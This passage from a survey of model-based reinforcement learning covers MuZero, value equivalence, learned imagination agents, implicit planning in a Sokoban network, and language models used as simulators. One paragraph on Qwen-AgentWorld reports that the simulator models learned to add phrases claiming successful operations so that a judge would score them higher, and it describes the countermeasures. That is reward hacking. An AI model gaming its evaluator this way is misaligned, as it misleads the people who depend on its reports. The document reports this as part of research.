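- The reward target uₖ is the reward the agent actually received.
- The value target zₖ is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards, plus the search's own value estimate for the state after them.
- The policy target πₖ is the share of visits each action received when the agent searched from that real state.

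The last term discourages large network weights θ. Errors at any of the five steps adjust all three networks, so h learns to keep the information g and f need for their predictions.

Suppose the robot takes the long way and collects the reward of 5. Training then moves the prior for the long way at the fork from 40% towards 75%, and the corridor's value from 3 towards 5. The next search starts from this better prior and these better values, and its results become new training targets. So MuZero, like Dreamer, trains its policy with the model, but the policy learns from search results instead of from practice on imagined rollouts.

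The five training steps follow only actions the agent actually took. Training doesn't directly correct the model's predictions about other actions, although the search may consider any of them.

### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero used 800 simulations per move in Go, chess and shogi. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, while using a smaller network to evaluate each node of the search tree. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and another 16 for training.

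On 57 Atari games, with 50 simulations per decision, MuZero achieved a median score of 2,041%, a record at the time, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. R2D2, the best model-free agent until then, had a median of 1,921% after nearly twice as much experience, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on old episodes with the latest networks to get new training targets. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of what the full version used, it reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent trained on the same number of frames.

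MuZero did badly in a few games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored 0, the human tester scored 4,753, and R2D2 scored about 2,000. Rewards in that game are rare, so a model that learns only from rewards and targets derived from them has very little to learn from until the agent gets its first reward. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since R2D2 also depends on rewards.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied how long trained agents searched. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches of up to ten seconds, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, and it did as well as AlphaZero using the real rules. In Atari, the score rose only slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior. The researchers suggest that the prior had absorbed the benefits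 of search by the end of training, and that the model was probably less accurate in Atari than in Go.

Search during training mattered more. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the same network trained with Q-learning and no search learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. MuZero learned an effective policy even with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

### Value equivalence

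A model that leaves out most of the world can still be good enough for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is so. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which takes any function v that assigns a number to each state and computes a one-step update under a policy π:

T_π v(s) = expected value of [r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

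Here π chooses the action a, and the model or the environment supplies the reward and the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

A model has less freedom when it must give the right updates for more policies and functions. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a model's transition probabilities contain 360 numbers that can vary freely. If the model must give the right updates for four suitably independent policies and five suitably independent functions, at most 200 free dimensions remain. With the same four policies and ten functions, none remain, so only a perfect model is equivalent.

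That is more than an agent needs for planning, so Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, dropped the arbitrary functions and kept only the values of policies. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each of them has the same value in every state of the model as in the real environment. Many different models can meet this condition, even when the set contains all policies. Any of them is good enough for planning, because a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. This holds even if the set contains only all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

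Suppose the robot's building has three rooms besides the fork. The robot collects a reward of 5 when it leaves the corridor, 10 when it leaves the vault and 0 when it leaves the empty room. The long way always leads to the corridor, but the robot's model predicts that it leads to the vault half the time and to the empty room the other half.

- real building: 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5
- model: 0 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.5

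The short way has a value of 1 in both the real building and the model. The model is always wrong about where the long way leads, but every policy has the same value in it as in the real building, so the robot makes the same choice with either. The model meets the 2021 definition, but it fails the earlier one if the set of functions includes a function that equals 1 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, because for the long way that function gives an update of 0.9 in the real building and 0 in the model.

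Grimm and colleagues found something similar in a small grid world with four rooms. One of their models contained many diagonal moves that the real grid doesn't allow, but its errors cancelled out, so every policy still had its correct value.

This kind of equivalence holds only while the rewards stay the same. If the reward in the vault fell from 10 to 2, the robot's model would value the long way at 0.9, and the robot would take the short way. But the real long way doesn't pass through the vault, so it would still be worth 4.5. A model that predicted the right rooms would value the long way correctly as soon as the robot knew about the change.

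The main argument for value equivalence is that models have limited capacity, and a model trained to predict the next state has to divide that capacity among all the details of the environment, including those with no effect on reward. In small test problems, Grimm and colleagues compared such models with models trained for value equivalence. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had to be very simple.

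MuZero fits this theory only in part. Grimm and colleagues (2021) showed that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss also reduces a bound on the model's errors in proper value equivalence, under a mild assumption about how value errors are spread over states. But the result covers only the policy that MuZero is currently using to gather data. The guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies, including ones the agent has never tried. When Grimm and colleagues also trained MuZero's model on the values of stored past policies, its median Atari score improved by a small but significant amount.

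### What MuZero's model gets right

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined the latent states of small MuZero agents in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The true state is the car's position and speed. MuZero's encoder recovered much of this structure without being trained to, and it stretched the space so that states of similar value lay close together. They also compared two latent paths for the same sequence of actions, one made by encoding each real observation and the other by encoding only the first and running the dynamics function from there. The paths went through completely different regions of the latent space, even though they should have represented the same journey. This doesn't by itself make the model bad for planning, because two different latent states can produce the same predictions,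 but it means that what the networks learn about real states may not carry over to imagined ones.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested MuZero's predictions directly. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*. All three environments were deterministic, so the researchers could compare the model's predicted return for any sequence of actions with the actual return.

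The first test used the easiest case, the policy that had gathered the model's training data. Predictions a step or so ahead were almost exact. The errors grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was ten steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five for *Breakout*. The model had been trained on horizons of these same lengths, so MuZero's model isn't fully value equivalent even for its own policy.

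Next they ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. This held in all three environments and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and its data less varied.

Many of those sequences are ones no sensible agent would choose, so errors on them might not matter much. For this reason, He and colleagues also tested each model on policies that the same agent had at other points in its training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later. These errors limit planning directly, because a search can't find a better policy if the model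 doesn't predict that the policy is better. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

One experiment tested how far the model by itself could improve a policy. It removed the value network from the search and instead estimated values with random rollouts in the model. It ran this search both with the policy prior and with a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability and so does not steer the search toward particular actions.

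| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some extent, far below the true model | better than the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | better than the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| *Breakout* | fails completely | no better than the prior alone |

In AlphaZero, the policy prior saves time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero, it also seems to keep the search close to actions the agent usually takes, for which the model is most accurate. In Cart Pole, early in training, He and colleagues found that the paths the search followed had smaller value errors with the policy prior than with a uniform one. Without the policy prior, a search is more likely to settle on actions that only look good because the model is wrong about them, a problem called model exploitation.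 Dreamer 4's penalty for moving away from human play works in a similar way, but its designers added it for this purpose, whereas MuZero's prior comes from AlphaZero, which used it for a different reason.

He and colleagues speculate that the model may help MuZero less through planning than by giving the networks a better way to represent values and policies. Their experiments don't test this directly.

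More recent accounts of value equivalence are consistent with these findings. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes MuZero as planning in a latent space without having to reconstruct observations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a value-equivalent model a "task-relevant misspecification", meaning one that is right about values and may be wrong about everything else. According to the survey, a simple model can be enough for a restricted set of policies even if it would simulate the environment poorly. He and colleagues' results show how narrow that set can be. MuZero's original dynamics function always predicts a single outcome. The survey also describes a 2022 extension to environments with chance events, which adds a step between the agent's action and the next state.

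### Where search helps

MuZero can use search to compute training targets, to choose actions while gathering data, and to choose actions after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these uses by switching them on one at a time. They used eight tasks: *Ms. Pac-Man*, a simplified version called Minipacman, the Atari game *Hero*, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three simulated control problems. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

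| What the agent uses tree search for | Median score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (targets look one step ahead) | 46.7 |
| Training targets only | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7 |
| Both | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions in the test | 100 |

Most of the gain came from search during training, which provided better targets and led the agent into situations that were more useful to learn from. Search at test time made a large difference only in 9-by-9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum. Deep search was often unnecessary even in training. Agents that looked only two steps ahead did reasonably well in Sokoban and Go.

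These results seem to conflict with another measurement by He and colleagues, who compared complete MuZero agents, including their value networks, with the same agents' policy priors. Search gave substantially better results throughout training. Hamrick and colleagues found that search gave fully trained agents an advantage of only 7.4 percentage points.

Timing probably explains part of the difference. Search helps more while the policy is still poor, and each improvement it finds becomes a training target, so the prior gradually catches up. He and colleagues suggest that the policies in the earlier work may have been close to optimal by the end. The tasks also differed. The value network matters too, because when random rollouts replaced it in He and colleagues' experiments, search gave only limited gains, and in *Breakout* it did not improve on the prior. The complete agent's advantage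 is therefore good evidence for searching with a model and a value network together, but weaker evidence that the model is accurate.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which removes model error. For finished agents, this raised the median score by only about 2 points. The score in *Ms. Pac-Man* more than doubled, but there the simulator let the search use information that the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. With the learned model, searching with 625 simulations gave a median score 4.7 points lower than searching with the normal number, possibly because errors built up along the longer paths.

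Breadth-first search, which tries all actions equally and ignores the prior, made scores collapse even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one leading to the highest value. An agent that did this played much worse than one that just followed its prior. Since the simulator makes no errors, the fault had to lie in the value network, which, like the model, is unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes. The prior therefore protects the search from errors in both the values and the model, and a better model would remove only the model's errors.

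Hamrick and colleagues tested whether planning helps agents in unfamiliar situations by training them on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then letting them search in new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores still levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes. The simulator accurately predicted the result of each move, but the agents still depended on a policy and a value function learned in other mazes.

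## Agents that learn when to imagine, and networks that plan without a separate model

MuZero runs the same kind of search before every move, and Dreamer practises on imagined rollouts of a fixed length. In both, programmers decided when to run the model and when to stop. An agent with learned control of imagining decides for itself when to simulate, what to simulate and when to stop. In implicit planning, a network with no separate world model or search procedure represents later moves in its internal activity, which steers the agent towards them.

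Much of the evidence on both topics comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one against a wall can make the level unsolvable. Research versions usually have four boxes and an open area of at most 8 by 8 squares.

### Learning how to use a model

Most planners use a fixed formula to turn rollouts into a choice, for example by adding up the predicted rewards. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns how to do this. At every step it runs one imagined rollout for each possible action. Each rollout begins with that action, and a small network that imitates the agent's policy chooses the later ones. A recurrent network, the rollout encoder, turns each rollout's predicted images and rewards into a list of numbers. The policy receives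 these lists together with the output of an ordinary network that sees only the real image. The policy can learn to use the rollouts in any way that raises its real reward, or to ignore them.

With rollouts of five steps, the agent solved 85% of Sokoban levels. A standard model-free agent solved less than 60%, and a larger one 70%. As a control, Weber and colleagues replaced the world model with one that returned the current image. This agent had the same architecture and did the same amount of computation but performed far worse, so the predictions must have helped.

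Weber and colleagues also tried a poor world model, whose rollouts soon lost some objects and duplicated others. The agent still did about as well, while a simpler agent that chose actions by their predicted returns failed badly with it. They conclude that the encoder can learn to ignore the later part of a rollout, where errors have accumulated. It can learn this only for the kinds of errors that occur in training.

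This agent learns how to interpret its rollouts but has little control over them. Before every move, it imagines one rollout for each available action, always with the same number of steps.

In 2023, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, in *Thinker*, gave the agent more control by treating imagining as a kind of action. Their method enlarges the action space, so that each choice has two parts: an ordinary action, and a decision whether to reset the model to the real present. An environment with four actions becomes one with eight. Each real move then works as follows:

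1. The model starts from the real state.
2. The agent chooses an action, and the model predicts the result.
3. If the agent also chose to reset, its next imagined action starts from the real state again. Otherwise it continues from the predicted one. A reset is compulsory after five steps in a row.
4. After 19 imagined steps, the agent chooses an action for the real environment.

The agent also receives a summary of its rollouts so far, including the average return, the highest return and the number of visits for each action. Tree search uses similar statistics, so the agent doesn't have to learn to plan from scratch. The agent failed to learn to plan when Chung and colleagues removed both the summary and its memory.

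Only real steps earn reward. The method changes the discount from γ to γ^(1/20) so that the imagined steps don't reduce the value of future rewards. For Sokoban, that raises the discount from 0.97 to about 0.9985 per step, which compounds to 0.97 over 20 steps. Since a high imagined return earns nothing, the agent has no incentive to seek rewards that exist only in the model. Chung and colleagues say this prevents model exploitation. That claim seems too strong, because a wrong prediction can still lead to a bad real move, and the agent learns not to rely on such predictions only if those moves turn out badly during training.

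After 50 million frames, the agent solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels, while the same learning algorithm without the model solved 56.7%. Ten steps per real move, nine of them imagined, were enough for the best performance. The agent also learned to reset a rollout when it reached an unrecoverable position. On 57 Atari games, the method raised the median score from 102% to 261% of the human level. It didn't help in *Q\*bert*, where moving to another box takes five or more actions, so a five-step rollout covers only one real decision.

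A Thinker agent decides what to simulate and when to abandon a rollout, but it must take exactly 19 imagined steps before each move, however easy or hard the move is. Chung and colleagues leave a flexible number of steps to future work. An agent that could choose the number might still use its model poorly. Some language agents, for example, fail to consult a simulator they could use.

### Solving a new combination by simulating it

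New Sokoban levels resemble old ones, so an agent can solve many of them with what it has already learned. To test an agent on a task that training could not have covered, the Obelisk Team (2025), in *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, let it learn how each element of a small grid world behaves but withheld one combination of elements until the test.

The world contains zombies, which chase the agent and reduce its reward, and "angels", which wander and kill zombies on contact. It also contains single-use blocks that let the agent either kill something or dig through a door. In the test, the agent starts among four zombies with one block nearby. One closed room holds a cow, which is worth a little reward, and another holds several angels. The best solution is to dig through the angels' door and let the angels kill the zombies, which earns 2 points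 per zombie. In training, any two of zombies, angels and blocks could appear together, but all three never did.

Each episode has three simulated trials of 30 steps and then one real trial. All four begin from the same situation, and the agent's memory carries over from one to the next. Only reward from the real trial trains the agent. The team also regularly generated 100 random tasks and added the ten with the largest improvement between the first and last trials to the training tasks, so that training favoured tasks where simulation helped.

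The simulated trials ran in the true simulator during training, but for the test the team substituted a learned world model, which had never seen the withheld combination either. The agent rarely opened the angels' door in its first simulated trial, but did so more often in later ones and in the real trial. The reward from the real trial rose over the course of training, though it levelled off well below the maximum of 8. With the true simulator instead of the world model, the agent opened the door about 85% of the time. Most of the drop in performance came from the part of the world model that predicts what happens next.

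The team measures the benefit of imagining by comparing the first simulated trial with the real one. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the agent gains nothing from scoring well in a simulated trial and may use it purely to explore. A second experiment gives better evidence. The team kept the trained agent's weights fixed and changed only the reward the agent received in simulation when an angel killed a zombie.

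| Simulated reward when an angel kills a zombie | Agent opens the door in the real trial (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 86 |
| 0 | 61 |
| −4 | 25 |

This resembles a devaluation test, which checks whether an agent changes its choice immediately, without new practice, when an outcome loses its value. The agent mostly passed. Opening the door in 61% of trials isn't necessarily a mistake when the reward is 0, since dead zombies can no longer hurt the agent. Opening it is much harder to justify when the reward is −4, so the fact that the agent still did so in 25% of trials suggests that it partly acted from habit or misjudged its simulations.

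The Obelisk agent has even less control over when to imagine than a Thinker agent, because it always runs three trials of the same length. But it chooses every action in those trials, and its final choice depends on their outcomes. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from a single test task.

### Planning without a separate model

A network without a world model can also do very well at Sokoban. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary model-free method to train a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It has three recurrent layers, each of which keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them using the neighbouring squares. The stack runs three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick".

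DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels after a billion steps, while an Imagination-Augmented Agent solved 84% in the same comparison. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with 34% for the Imagination-Augmented Agent. After 50 million frames, Thinker solved 95% of levels, only slightly more than the 93% DRC had solved at the same point in its original tests.

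Guez and colleagues present DRC as a general network with no special structure for planning. Chung and colleagues instead attribute its success to a design that suits the game. Each layer has the same layout as the board, and a push affects only neighbouring squares, so the network doesn't have to learn this geometry.

Good play doesn't prove that DRC plans. It might have a large store of habits, each linking a familiar pattern of walls and boxes directly to a move. Such a store could cope with many new levels, because the same patterns recur. If the network plans, several further things should be true:

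- Its activations should contain later moves before the agent makes them.
- Changing those activations should change the later moves to match.
- Extra computing time with the same image should improve the plan.
- The plan should adapt to situations unlike those in training.
- The network should weigh alternatives by their consequences.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for an agent's later moves in its network's activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a piece of information from activations. One set of probes took the 32 numbers a layer stores for one square and predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another set predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. The probes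 did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information. The predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their probes could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. Each probe has a direction in activation space for each possible answer, such as "left" or "never". Adding that direction to a square's activations makes the network represent that answer there. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They added "never" along the short route and the correct movement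 direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Success (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

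Random directions sometimes worked too, though how often varied widely between random sets, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the short route. But the probe directions worked much more often, especially in the third layer. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the new plan itself, which there would be no reason to expect if it had only stored separate habits.

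The levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues tested standard hard levels, where changing the predicted direction of a box produced the intended move 49.3% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that didn't obviously ruin the level. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually found a better one.

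### What extra computing time did

When Guez and colleagues made DRC wait at the start of a level, giving it more ticks with the same image, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve. Bush and colleagues used probes to follow the plan during a wait of five steps, or 15 ticks, and found that the plan predicted the agent's later moves with steadily increasing accuracy. They also examined the network at many points in its training and found that it began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could read its plans well.

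Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. Without the extra steps, DRC tended to push the first box to a target about four steps too early in the levels it solved only with the extra time.

The network had also found a way to get more time without help. At the start of a level it sometimes walked in a circle and returned to the same square without touching a box. Every step costs reward, so this looks like a mistake, but several results suggest that it gives the network time to plan:

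- The plan was worse than usual when a circle began, and then improved about 60% faster per step than at other times.
- Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

DRC therefore has some control over when and for how long it plans, unlike Thinker and the Obelisk agent. Some circles may still be accidental, since the improvements during circles and ordinary steps overlap.

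### Unfamiliar levels

Bush and colleagues found examples of sensible plans in levels with extra boxes, with walls that appeared or disappeared, and even with no agent on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced DRC's output stage, which accepts only one board size, to test the network on larger boards. The adapted network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training levels in both dimensions. In simple zigzag mazes, it succeeded at sizes up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however long it waited.

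So the network's planning extends beyond its training, but not indefinitely. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network playing Sokoban. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of how DRC plans. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store parts of a path. High activity in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing the information these path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random.

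The network builds a plan in four overlapping stages:

1. Boxes and targets activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. The connections between squares extend these short paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Straight extensions are stronger than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and can erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

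The connections in the second stage encode where a box ends up after a push, so DRC contains part of a world model even though nobody gave it one. The model is only partial because DRC extends paths square by square and doesn't predict complete future boards. Knowing the mechanism helped the researchers get the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, which they did by making these connections 1.4 times stronger. They found the same kinds of connection in four other networks that they trained separately.

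It is less clear whether DRC weighs alternatives by their consequences. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search in this sense. The 2025 work shows that competing paths can be active at the same time. In a level with two equally good routes, one suppressed the other, but both stayed active when the researchers cut the connections between them.

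This competition accounts for some consequences, because a path that runs into a wall loses its activity, but the activity doesn't reflect the penalty for each step. The network usually takes shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. Taufeeque and colleagues still describe DRC as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence that the network compares plans by their value is weaker than the strong evidence that it has an internal plan.

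DRC also couldn't pass the kind of devaluation test that the Obelisk agent mostly passed. Its input includes the board but no information about reward, so if one target became worthless, DRC would keep planning to push boxes there until further training changed its weights.

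## Language models used as simulators

DRC acquired part of a world model while learning to play a single puzzle. Language models have much broader knowledge to draw on, because their training text describes countless actions and their results. A language world model is a language model that predicts, in text, what an action would lead to. Given the record of a computer session and a command to list the files in a folder, it should produce the list the computer would print. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the next observation o:

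p(oₜ₊₁ | d, hₜ, aₜ)

Here d is a description of the environment, hₜ is the history of actions and observations so far, and aₜ is the new action.

Zhu points out that next-word prediction can produce a policy as well as a world model. The model learns to choose actions from records that stop just before an action, and to predict consequences from records that stop just after one.

Language models can also write plans, but a plan lists actions without predicting their results. For example, the plan "Open the orders page, select the shoes, request a refund" doesn't include the prediction that the orders page will show a refund button next to the shoes, which may turn out to be wrong. An agent can be good at planning and bad at prediction, or the reverse. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot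 that sensibly plans to open a window to let smoke out, but fails to predict that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill.

A planner can search over a language model's predictions, another agent can train on them, or an agent can make the predictions in its own reasoning before it acts.

### Choosing between imagined web pages

In Reasoning via Planning (2023), Shibo Hao and colleagues used one language model both as an agent that proposed the next step in solving a problem and as a world model that predicted the situation after that step. In a block-stacking puzzle, the model might propose putting the red block on the blue one, then predict the new arrangement of the blocks. The system used Monte Carlo tree search, as MuZero does, to choose which steps to explore further. The two roles used different prompts and required no extra training.

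WebDreamer (Gu et al., 2024) uses a language model to predict the results of an agent's actions on a website before the agent takes them. An agent that searched by trying actions on the real site would have to click and go back many times, and it can't undo some actions, such as placing an order.

1. **Propose.** The language model suggests three actions: click "My orders", click "Help", or click "Shoes".
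2. **Imagine.** It describes the page each click would open. "My orders" should show past purchases with a button to return each one, "Help" a list of articles, and "Shoes" a page of products for sale.
3. **Score.** It rates each imagined page several times, giving 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on the right track, and 0 otherwise. If "My orders" gets 0.5 every time, "Help" gets 0.5 twice and 0 once, and "Shoes" always gets 0, the averages are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.
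4. **Act.** The agent clicks "My orders", reads the real page, and starts again.

This is model predictive control with text in place of latent states. The same language model proposes actions, predicts their results and scores them, so a mistaken assumption can affect all three steps. If this shop handles returns only by phone, the predicted button doesn't exist, but "My orders" still gets the highest score, and the error shows only when the real page loads. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, add that explicit world models like WebDreamer's can require more computation for each decision and may not match the policy that uses them.

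*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) applies the same approach to software tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting language models to external tools.) The agent drafts a series of tool calls, receives a simulated result for each, and revises the series until it looks workable or the agent reaches a limit. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that, in tests on more than twenty tasks, this made tool calls succeed more often and made their parameters more accurate. WebDreamer checks the real page after every click, whereas this agent plans a whole series of calls from simulated results, so an early wrong prediction can affect all the later calls.

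### Training agents in a simulated environment

A language model can also simulate an entire environment for another agent to practise in. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, that Alibaba's Qwen team built for this purpose. They simulate seven kinds of environment: software tools, web search, command-line terminals, programming projects, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For the last three, they predict a text description of the screen rather than an image.

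The team collected more than 10 million recorded interactions from three sources. It ran agents on generated tasks in its own virtual machines, gathered public records such as terminal sessions, and reused records from training earlier Qwen models. It removed the agents' reasoning from the records and kept only the actions and the environment's responses. Training had three stages:

1. The models learned to predict responses from the records, and also read specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. Many tool responses mostly repeat the request, so the team used only 5% or 10% of the text in such responses for learning.
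2. The models learned from 7,094 examples to reason in writing before making a prediction.
3. In reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples, another language model compared each prediction with the real response and scored it. Programs that check specific facts supplied a tenth of the reward.

In the last stage, the models learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to their predictions, a form of reward hacking that raised their scores without making the simulation more accurate. To counter this, the team used the programmed checks, required exact matches where only one answer could be right, and hid the models' reasoning from the judge.

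To measure fidelity, the team built a test of 2,170 predictions from real interactions of five leading models with nine established benchmarks. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and rated the prediction's format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier turns, realism and completeness. The rules varied with the content. For example, the result of a calculation had to match exactly, but the version number of a preinstalled program only had to be plausible, because no simulator could predict it.

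| Fidelity score (0–100) | Terminal | Programming | Search | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 35B before world-model training | 46.1 | 47.6 | 26.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld 35B | 54.0 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen 397B before world-model training | 55.3 | 64.4 | 30.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld 397B | 57.7 | 68.5 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 37.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 35.1 | 56.6 |

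The larger model leads GPT-5.4 by less than half a point, which means little. The effect of the training is clearer, especially for the smaller model. All models did worst on search, where they have to predict what a constantly changing web contains. The scores are averages of ratings, so a score of 58.7 doesn't mean that 58.7% of predictions were correct. Two other judges gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 did but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

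Training in the simulator also improved an agent's performance outside it, which is the more important test. The team first had the 397B model simulate 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI agents that was not in the model's training data. After practising in them, a 35B agent improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of personal-agent tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When an ordinary language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, was the simulator, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the gain depended on the quality of the simulation.

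Practice in the simulator at first helped the agent little with software tools. Its success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of tasks in 32 applications, and rose from 21.5% to 24.6% on the MCPMark benchmark. The team then gave the simulator detailed instructions about each environment and told it to introduce difficulties, such as failed calls and incomplete results. The success rate rose to 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark. Because the instructions both gave the simulator more information and made the practice harder, the comparison doesn't show which change helped more.

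For search, the team invented 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of several hundred consistent facts. An agent can't answer questions about a fictional smartphone market from memory, so it has to search. It also can't later mistake what it read during practice for facts about the real world. The team instructed the simulator to keep full answers out of its search results, so the agent had to open the pages. On WideSearch, a benchmark in which an agent fills in tables with information from the web, the 35B agent's score for individual table entries rose from 34.0 to 50.3. A 397B agent, which started at 70.1, gained 3.9 points.

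An agent that practised with a live search engine reached only 45.6 over the first 60 training steps. The agent trained in the fictional worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the one trained on live search dropped to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information to answer from. The advantage may therefore come from withholding answers in the search results rather than from the simulation. Using a filter to shorten real search results might have produced the same habit of opening more pages.

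A simulator can also be much narrower and predict only one number. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. Testing one proposal can take 45 hours on a high-end processor, and reinforcement learning would need about 25,600 tests, at a cost of more than $16 million. They therefore used a second language model as a world model, which predicted the gain from each proposal based on the records of 100 real experiments.

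Lin and colleagues then tested the trained model's proposals in real experiments on unfamiliar tasks. For ordinary language models, which write one word after another, the proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Proposals from GPT-6-sol, a leading general model, reduced it by 6.5. Before this training, their model's proposals increased it by 7.9. About 39% of the trained model's proposals still made results worse, compared with about 30% for GPT-6-sol when it could read 300 experimental records. Training also needed occasional real experiments on the proposals predicted to work best. Lin and colleagues report that when no new records were added, the predictions eventually ranked proposals worse than chance.

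### Accuracy over many steps

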